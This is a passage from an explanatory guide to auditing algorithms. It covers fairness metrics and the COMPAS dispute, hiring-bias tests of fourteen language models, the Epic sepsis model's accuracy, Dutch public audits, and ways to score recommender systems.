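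A risk score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose a score of 9 means an 80% risk and a score of 5 means a 50% risk in both groups. If most flagged people in one group score 9 and most in the other score 5, the score is still calibrated, but flags are correct more often in the first group.

The available data often determines which metric an auditor can use. A supermarket that hires twenty of 500 applicants will see how those twenty perform, so in time it could estimate the positive predictive value, the share of people selected who turn out to be capable. It can't calculate the false negative rate, the share of capable applicants it rejected, because it will never learn how the other 480 would have performed. Yet a capable rejected applicant would want that figure. Selection rates don't require performance data, but they do require each applicant's race or sex,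 which employers often don't have.

A counterfactual test avoids both problems because the auditor invents the applicants and changes only a name or another group marker. But it detects only the effect of that marker. If the tool penalises career gaps and more women than men have them, swapping "James" for "Emily" will not change the result. Comparing selection rates will reveal the difference, but not its cause.

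### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures began in 2016, when ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial and based their main comparison of errors on 7,214 people with two years of follow-up.

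COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are the results for Black and white defendants, with the first three rows calculated from ProPublica's counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
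| Labelled higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to be labeled low risk.

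Northpointe, the vendor, replied that these error rates ignored the difference in base rates. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, summarises the reply, which defended COMPAS on predictive parity, meaning that defendants labelled higher-risk are about equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Among defendants given that label, it was wrong slightly more often for white defendants (41%) than for Black defendants (37%).

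Each side was right by its own measure. Critics also argued that ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the error rates stayed unbalanced at higher cut-offs. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the disparity in false positives grew to about three to one.

A later correction affected Northpointe's metric more than ProPublica's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset, 45.1% of the total instead of 36.2%. This has little effect on the FPR or the FNR, since each is calculated from only reoffenders or only non-reoffenders, but the PPV is calculated from both. If the error rates stayed as ProPublica reported them, the PPV for all defendants would fall from 61% to about 52%. Northpointe's comparison between groups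 might still hold, but a judge would have reason to trust a higher-risk label less.

### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe could not have fixed the error rates without giving up something else. Take *N* people, of whom a share *p* will reoffend. The tool correctly flags TP = *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. The definition of PPV rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing FP by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the formula that Chouldechova used:

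FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here is an example with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Will reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
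| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Will not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Suppose a court orders the vendor to bring group A's false positive rate down to group B's 4.4%. If the PPV stays at 80%, the FNR has to rise to 82.5%, so the tool would miss 825 of group A's 1,000 reoffenders. If the FNR stays at 30%, the PPV has to rise to 94%, so flagged people in group A would be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in group B.

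Demographic parity is part of the same conflict. The tool in the example violates demographic parity because it flags 44% of group A and 17.5% of group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ, apart from special cases such as perfect prediction. The Smart Check figures are consistent with this, as they imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases in the test deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

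The formula has often been used to defend COMPAS, but it shows only that some of the imbalance was unavoidable. If white defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, their lower base rate would have given them an FPR of 27.5%. Their actual FPR was 23.5%, so base rates do not account for the entire gap.

The formula also does not show that predictive parity is the right choice. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and calculates the effect of unequal error rates if judges punished high-risk defendants more severely. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average punishments would differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in FPR. If a higher-risk label added six months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 1.3 months more on average than white ones.

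The formula also takes the base rates as given. ProPublica's figures count arrests, and people can offend without being caught.

### Can the conflict be eased?

One way to choose a measure is by what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads against one threshold. This is sensible, but COMPAS both informs detention and is a score that a judge reads, so neither side could settle the dispute over it by pointing to its use.

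Another option is to require only approximate equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports a study of 18 real datasets in which slightly loosening the criteria produced many models that came close to meeting several at once. This helps most when base rates are similar. In the example above, the gap between 17.5% and 4.4% is too large for a slight loosening to close.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness there is to distribute. Their result applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole:

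imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(A given *Y* = 1) − P(A given *Y* = 0)]

Imbalance is the difference in average score between groups among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference in outcomes between groups among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The term in brackets is group A's share of the people who have the property, minus its share of those who do not.

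Among the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data, 66.3% of those who reoffended and 54.7% of those who didn't were Black, so the bracket is about 0.12. No adjustment to the score can change that number, but a more accurate score reduces the MSE, and halving the MSE would halve the total. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many fairness interventions mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. An auditor whose client has "debiased" a tool should therefore ask for every measure before and after the change. A low total alone is not enough, because unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out.

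Vendors can also equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold, although two people with the same score may then get different decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar, whose work Elzayn and Goldin cite, showed that a score can be calibrated while the decisions made from it have equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people decide whether to offend partly in response to the decision rule, the rule changes the base rates, and in the paper's model some rules satisfy both error rate balance and predictive parity. The paper proves that such rules exist under certain assumptions, but a court would still have to find one.

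### The four-fifths rule

Hiring audits mostly use the impact ratio, with a threshold of 0.8. *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces this threshold to a panel of 32 professionals that a California commission convened in 1971. Federal agencies adopted it in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, says that enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The same paragraph contains exceptions that many summaries leave out. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant.

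The four-fifths rule helps regulators decide what to investigate. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) explains that American courts give more weight to significance tests, and that even a significant disparity only starts a case, because the employer can respond that the practice is necessary for the business. The paper criticises popular fairness software for turning the rule into a metric called "disparate impact", because a ratio can't settle the legal question. Some versions of the metric also compare each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest selection rate, which is a different test whenever a minority group has the highest rate.

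The impact ratio depends on whether the auditor counts passes or failures. If a basic screening test passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold. But the test rejects 2% of men and 10% of women, so a woman is five times as likely as a man to fail.

The rule's official status is also changing. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with the final rule projected to be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. Rescission would leave in place the statute that lets applicants sue over disparate impact, as well as state and local rules,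 including the ratio that New York City prescribes for hiring tools.

### How many people are enough

Suppose an employer selects 30% of men and 24% of women. The impact ratio is exactly 0.8. Whether that means anything depends on how many people applied. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the gap between two selection rates *a* and *b* is

√[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*].

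| | 100 per group | 2,500 per group |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 30 men, 24 women | 750 men, 600 women |
| Standard error of the gap | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −6.3 to 18.3 points | 3.5 to 8.5 points |
| 95% interval for the impact ratio | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal | About 34% | About 2 in a million |

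With 100 people per group, the result is compatible with a large bias against women, a modest one against men, or none. With 2,500 per group, the bias against women is clear, but the auditor still can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8, because the interval includes values on both sides. An auditor would need around 850 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

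*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule often flags fair procedures and often misses unfair ones. For example, if an employer selects from two groups of 100 and each person has the same 30% chance, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about three times in ten. With 2,500 people per group, selection rates of 30% and 26% give a ratio of 0.87, which passes, although chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 audits. An auditor should report the ratio with its confidence interval so that readers can see both problems.

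### Combined groups

Audits by sex and by race can both miss discrimination against people who belong to particular combinations of the two. Imagine 100 applicants in each of four groups:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants selected | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| White applicants selected | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Both races | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The tool selects Black women at a third of the rate of Black men, but an auditor who compared only men with women and Black with white applicants would report equal selection rates.

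Real combined groups are usually much smaller. If 20 of the supermarket's 500 applicants are Black women and the tool shortlists a tenth of all applicants, it will shortlist none of those 20 about 12% of the time even if it treats everyone alike. Dividing people by sex, five racial categories and three age bands creates 30 groups, and testing each at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms.

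Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes choosing the test by group size, with a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. The method also gives the smallest disparity that an auditor could detect in each group. Publishing that figure would stop readers from treating a failure to detect bias as proof that none exists. It would also answer part of the sample-size objection from pymetrics, since a vendor could report which disparities its data can rule out. Auditors can also combine several years of records, which the 1978 Guidelines allow when numbers are small, or invent as many applicants as they need.

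### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Every measure that uses a true outcome depends on accurate records of that outcome. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police arrest 270 of them in the first and 180 in the second. The records will show base rates of 27% and 18%, and an auditor will attribute differences in error rates to a difference in behaviour that does not exist. The error rates will also be wrong. If the tool correctly flags a reoffender whom the police never catch, the auditor will count a false positive, and this mistake will be more common in the second neighbourhood. The heavily policed group may therefore look better treated than it is.

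Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the classic case of this problem, known as label bias, in 2019. American hospitals were using a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and used that as a stand-in for need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so at the same score Black patients were sicker. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If Black and white patients had needed to be equally sick to qualify, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

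An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed the program. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had medical records and compared scores with illness. The supermarket has a similar problem if its tool learns from managers' ratings of past employees. If managers underrate women, the tool will predict that women will perform poorly, and the managers' later ratings will appear to confirm the prediction. The auditor could compare the ratings with something that managers influence less, such as attendance or checkout errors.

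Selection rates and name-swap tests do not use outcome data, so label bias does not affect them. For the same reason, they cannot show whether the tool picks good workers.

### Fourteen language models read the same résumés

Name-swap tests suit language models particularly well, because an auditor can submit thousands of applications cheaply. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements. For each advertisement, they invented four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They tested every model on 24,024 of these pairs, and thirteen of the models also on 48,048 pairs that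 differed by gender.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results would not remain significant after a correction for testing so many models. The other four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten later models favoured women and two showed no clear preference. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models, probably because of changes in how developers train them after the initial training on text.

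The impact ratios and shares of pairs with different answers shown below are calculated from the published figures. The two measures lead to different conclusions about the same models.

| Model and test | Yes answers | Gap | Impact ratio | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 91% | 2.12 points for white names | 0.98 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 42% | 3.01 points for Black names | 0.93 | 15.2% |
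| GPT-5.4-mini, race | 78% | Not significant | 1.00 | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b, race | 13% | Not significant | 0.99 | 11.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 25% | 5.80 points for women | 0.79 | 10.5% |

Under the four-fifths rule, all fourteen models would pass on race, including GPT-3.5-turbo, so the study's main finding would disappear. Only Claude 3 Haiku would fail, for favouring women. Comparing rejection rates instead would again raise concern about GPT-3.5-turbo, which rejected Black names about a quarter more often than white ones. Gao and colleagues note that its gap is larger than the 1.6 percentage points found in a large field experiment with human employers. But the model accepted nine in ten candidates, so the comparison would look quite different as a ratio. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callbacks were rare, so a gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for white names.

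The last column, the share of otherwise identical pairs that got different answers, is closest to what an individual applicant would complain about. By that measure GPT-5.4-mini, which Gao and colleagues present as neutral, did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. It treated 7.4% of pairs differently, but the differences favoured each race about equally often, so they cancelled out in the racial gap. A model that decided at random with even odds would also show no racial gap, but it would treat half of all pairs differently. If GPT-oss-120b's answers were random with the same low rate of yeses, about 23% of pairs would get different answers. The actual figure was 11.7%, about half that.

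Some of those splits may have nothing to do with race. A model might respond to the spelling of a particular name, or give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Auditors could check for this by adding pairs with two white names or two Black names.

The study also has only one model from before 2024, which is weak support for a claim about generations. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which newer language-model systems for screening résumés still reproduced many of the familiar race and gender disparities. The setup clearly matters, because GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although Gao and colleagues built the profiles in much the same way. A yes-or-no answer can also hide small preferences that would move a candidate up or down a ranking. *Quantifying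 Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by also asking how qualified the candidate is.

For the supermarket, the better test would be to submit the paired résumés to its own tool and compare their ranks, then calculate selection rates for its real applicants, since each step would cover something the other misses. Gao and colleagues open with a June 2026 ruling that Workday, a large vendor of screening software, must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Their pairs could not have tested the age claim, because both candidates in every pair were the same age.

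## Measuring accuracy and efficiency

A lottery would pass many tests for bias because it gives every applicant the same chance, but it would select people without regard to whether they can do the job. The supermarket bought its résumé-ranking tool to produce a better shortlist than a lottery would. To check whether it does, an auditor first has to define "accuracy" and "efficiency", because people use these words for at least five different things.

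| Meaning | Question about the tool | Who tends to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | How often do the tool's predictions match the recorded answers? | Vendor |
| Effect on the real outcome | Do the stores get better staff than they would have hired anyway? | Deployer |
| Stability under irrelevant changes | Does a résumé keep its rank in another file format? | Affected person |
| Economy in the use of data | Would the ranking be as good without applicants' postcodes? | Affected person |
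| Value for money | Is the benefit worth the licence fee and the staff time? | Deployer, or a public audit office if the deployer is a government body |

A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It might predict managers' ratings almost perfectly on the vendor's data and still not improve hiring, because the recruiter was already choosing the same people.

Stability and economy are fairly quick to test compared with the other questions. For stability, the auditor submits the same résumé in two formats and records how many places it moves in the ranking. For economy, the vendor retrains the tool several times, leaving out a different type of data each time. If accuracy doesn't fall, the tool probably doesn't need the omitted data.

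### Testing a promised benefit

The auditor starts by writing down the promised benefit as a claim that could turn out to be false. "Better hires" is too vague, so the auditor might write "At least 16 of the 20 new staff will still be working here in six months, and the recruiter will read 50 résumés instead of 500."

The auditor next chooses what to compare the tool with. Alternatives include reading fifty résumés at random, sorting applicants by a simple rule such as years of shop experience, or having staff read all 500. If the tool beats random choice but not the simple rule, the supermarket could do at least as well by sorting a spreadsheet, without paying for the tool.

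The auditor then tests the tool on the deployer's own applicants, since the vendor's test data may come from a very different employer. Ideally the tool's rankings are hidden from the recruiter at first, so that they can't influence the decisions the auditor will compare them with. The recruiter could also read a random fifty of the 450 résumés that the tool ranked below the top fifty, mixed in with the top fifty. If five of the lower-ranked applicants deserved an interview, the tool probably missed about 45 such people, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from roughly 20 to 95. This estimate reflects only the recruiter's opinion of those applicants.

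Finally, the auditor counts each kind of error and asks the people affected how much it harms them. A much-studied medical tool shows how much this step can matter.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and delays in treating it can be fatal. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, so a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it about four times in five.

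*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested this claim on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of only 0.63.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that much of the difference came from definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when clinicians intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients or hospitals. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

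### Pricing the errors

The model sent an alert in 6,971 of the stays. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 who did. The table uses the study's counts to compare the model with a hypothetical product that never sends an alert, under two possible weights for a missed case.

| | Epic's model | Product that never alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 30,618 (79.6%) | 35,903 (93.4%) |
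| False alarms | 6,128 | 0 |
| Missed cases | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Total cost if a missed case is as bad as 1 false alarm | 7,837 | 2,552 |
| Total cost if a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms | 40,308 | 51,040 |

The useless product is more accurate because most patients don't have sepsis. It is also the better choice if a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful. But a false alarm mainly affects nurses, who spend a few minutes checking the patient, while a missed case affects the patient, who may die. If a missed case is more than about 7.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, Epic's model is better.

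The relevant comparison for a hospital is ordinary care, because doctors and nurses find sepsis without software. Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway. The alerts could have helped at most the other 183, and they also led to 6,788 checks that added nothing. The model is therefore worth adding to ordinary care only if a missed case counts as much as about 37 false alarms. If a missed case counts as much as 20, the model is better than a product that never alerts but worse than ordinary care.

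A manager short of nurses might accept 10 false alarms to catch one more real case, while a patient might accept 500, and they would reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The calculation also leaves out the risk that nurses who see too many false alarms will start to ignore real ones, which should worry them both. An auditor can't settle the acceptable number alone, but can publish the break-even point so that readers can compare it with the number they would accept.

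### What happened after the Michigan study

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

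In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

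| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

This time the results largely supported the vendor's claim of an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But most alerts were still false, and a high AUROC did not guarantee reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Thresholds also differed between sites, which is another reason to test locally. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert only in Michigan.

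The figures look worse to a nurse, because the table counts each patient once but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In Michigan, staff would have had to respond to 69 high scores to find one case that began within the next four hours.

Wong and colleagues tested the model after the hospitals had switched it on, so its alerts could have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. That would have inflated the model's measured accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals started using it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version silently for almost six months in a Massachusetts hospital group. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard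 definitions of sepsis they used. A vendor who chose the definition afterwards could truthfully quote the highest figure, so the parties to an audit should agree on a definition beforehand.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model identified sepsis before doctors suspected it. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected.

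In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found bad results for the first version, more than 100 health care organisations still had it, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. Their study was not designed to show whether either version saves lives, which would require comparing outcomes for patients with and without the alerts, ideally in a randomised trial.

### Public audit offices

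National audit offices check how governments spend money, so they are the auditors most likely to ask whether an algorithm is worth what it costs. The Netherlands Court of Audit checks whether the Dutch government carries out policy economically, efficiently and effectively. In 2022 it published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. It chose algorithms that affected many people or carried a high risk, from different areas of government. Some were simple, such as one that matches traffic fines to number plates.

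The court, which published the full report under its Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, tested the nine algorithms on governance, data and models, privacy, IT management and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements: those used for traffic fines, assessing medical fitness to drive and checking benefit payments. The other six failed for different reasons. For example, the office responsible for identity data couldn't independently verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly, and the police did not check their crime forecasting system for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

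These requirements mostly concern whether an agency has its algorithm under control, not how much work or money the algorithm saves. However, the court noted in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) that when the Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm for assessing care budget applications, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

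The minister for digitalisation promised action, but the court found the responses of the police and the migration service worrying. Two years later, the court surveyed 70 government organisations and reported in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that for 35% of the AI systems in use, nobody knew whether they met expectations, in some cases because the organisation had never set any goals. Organisations had also abandoned 141 systems, though they said 58% of these had worked as well as expected or better. A system can evidently meet expectations and still not be worth keeping, for example because nobody has time to develop it further.

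Two audits from May 2026 tried to find out what algorithms had achieved in practice. One covered the risk profiles that Dutch customs uses to select shipments of military and other sensitive goods for inspection. In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), the court found that customs could not show whether the profiles reduced the number of inspections or helped inspectors find anything. Customs also met none of the court's standards for IT management.

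The police had much better formal controls. Their iTrechter system searches data from roadside cameras for patterns that suggest crime, and officers decide which vehicles to stop. According to the court's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the police at least partly controlled most of the 48 risks the court checked, and a prosecutor had to approve each search profile. But the motorway team in the audit did not record what its alerts led to, so nobody could calculate how many had uncovered a crime or how many had led officers to stop an innocent driver.

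The Dutch court and its counterparts in Finland, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, dates the guide to 2020 and its latest update to 2023. The guide includes a catalogue of audit questions and a spreadsheet for working through them. It covers only systems that learn from data. The Dutch court's own framework also covers simpler systems, which matters because a plain rule can wrongly refuse someone a benefit just as easily as a trained model can.

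The Swiss Federal Audit Office's newer *Guide artificial intelligence audit* (2026) puts more weight on money. It says that spending on AI should rest on benefits that an agency can demonstrate within a reasonable time, and it lists cost-effectiveness as one of three kinds of risk for auditors to examine, alongside trustworthiness and competence. To follow this advice, an agency would have to record results from the day it launched a system, which Dutch customs and the motorway police had not done.

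### Should an audit first ask whether the system works?

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that it should. They say that AI systems in use often do not work, and that academics, journalists and policymakers tend to debate the ethics of a system without checking whether it brings any benefit. Checking this first can make much of that debate unnecessary. If the supermarket's tool does no better than sorting applicants by experience, the supermarket can drop it without deciding how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. Whether the tool works also affects the ethics, because wrongly rejecting applicants is hard to justify if the tool helps nobody.

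Critics can reply that a system may work and still be unjust. Suppose the tool correctly predicts that parents of young children leave supermarket jobs sooner. The more accurate it is, the more consistently it will keep those parents out of work. Whether a system works also depends on whose goal the auditor has in mind. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted patients' costs well but predicted their health needs badly.

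This reply doesn't defeat the case for testing whether systems work, since Raji, Kumar and colleagues call that a necessary first step and do not claim it is enough. A stronger objection is to testing first, because testing a system properly often means using it on real people, as Amsterdam did in its Smart Check pilot. Before anyone ran the software, an auditor could have weighed the Participation Council's objection that the scheme was disproportionate.

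It therefore makes sense to ask first whether the use would be acceptable if the system worked perfectly. If it would not, no trial is needed. Otherwise, the auditor can test whether the system beats the alternatives, and then examine who bears its errors.

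## Measuring personalised relevance

To audit a recommender, search engine or social media feed, the auditor has to measure how well a list of items suits a particular person, and must first decide what "suits" means and who judges it. These systems pick a few items from an enormous supply, many different selections could be good, and each user sees something different. An auditor can check a sepsis model against hospital records because the hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but there is no comparable record of which ten videos a platform should have offered someone.

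### Scoring a ranked list

The simplest measure is precision at *k*, the share of the first *k* items that are relevant to the user. If someone wants to see three of the first five videos, precision at 5 is 0.6. The order of the five does not affect the score, and each item counts as either relevant or not.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes account of order and of degrees of relevance. The auditor gives each item a gain, meaning its value to the user, and divides it by a number that grows with the item's position, because people often stop before they reach the bottom of a list:

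DCG at *k* = sum of gain(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1) for positions *i* = 1 to *k*

nDCG at *k* = DCG at *k* / DCG at *k* for the best possible order

Suppose a platform ranks four posts for a user by how often similar users click on them, and the user then rates the value of each post from 0 to 3.

| Position | Click rate | Stated value | 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) | Discounted value | Discounted value in the best order (3, 3, 1, 0) |
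|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9% | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 6% | 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 3 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 3.42 | 5.39 |

The ranking scores a perfect 1 if the auditor uses click rates as gains, but 3.42 / 5.39, or about 0.63, if the auditor uses the user's ratings.

That is the lowest score any order of these four posts could get, although it may look fair. A random order would average 0.83. For a user who looks at only the first two posts, nDCG at 2 is 0.13, and precision at 2 is zero if "relevant" means a rating of 2 or more. Some versions of the formula use 2 to the power of the rating, minus 1, as the gain, which lowers the score for all four posts to 0.60. An auditor who reports nDCG should therefore state the formula and *k*, and give the score of a random order for comparison.

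The metric also measures only how well the system orders the available items, so four equally dull posts score 1 in any order. If the lowest gain is zero, a dull post counts the same as one the user regrets seeing. Negative gains would separate the two, but the best possible total can then be zero or negative, which makes the ratio meaningless. Reporting the share of regretted items separately is simpler.

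### Each stakeholder's metric

Clicks and ratings are only two of the possible standards. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) discuss others in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*. They argue that researchers have evaluated recommenders almost entirely from the viewpoint of the person receiving the recommendations. Like Brown and colleagues, they start with the people affected and work towards metrics, and they want evaluators to check with each group that the metrics represent its goals.

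| Stakeholder | Goal | Possible metric | What the metric can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Revenue and returning customers | Engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time | Whether users were glad they looked |
| User | Enjoyment, wellbeing, learning | Stated preference, or the share of items the user regrets | Harm to other people |
| Creator | An audience | Exposure to new people | Whether those people wanted the item |
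| Regulator | Protection of the public | Exposure to harmful material, or diversity | How much users like the result |

Burke and colleagues describe a metric for one creator, a musician on a streaming service. The score is *n* / *A*, where *A* is the number of people who already play the musician's songs more than a set number of times a month, and *n* is the number of other listeners who were offered one of the songs and played it to the end. A singer with 200 regular listeners and 50 new ones scores 0.25, while a star with 2 million regulars and 100,000 new listeners scores 0.05. Burke and colleagues note that a low score isn't necessarily a problem for a star. The metric ignores failed recommendations. The singer would score 0.25 whether the service offered the song to 60 people or to 10,000, although in the second case 9,950 of them didn't finish it.

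A regulator can treat a high score on a platform's own metric as evidence of harm. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of its "For You" feed leading users into "rabbit holes", according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The Commission said that when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the algorithm counts this as interest and recommends more of them. TikTok disputes the finding.

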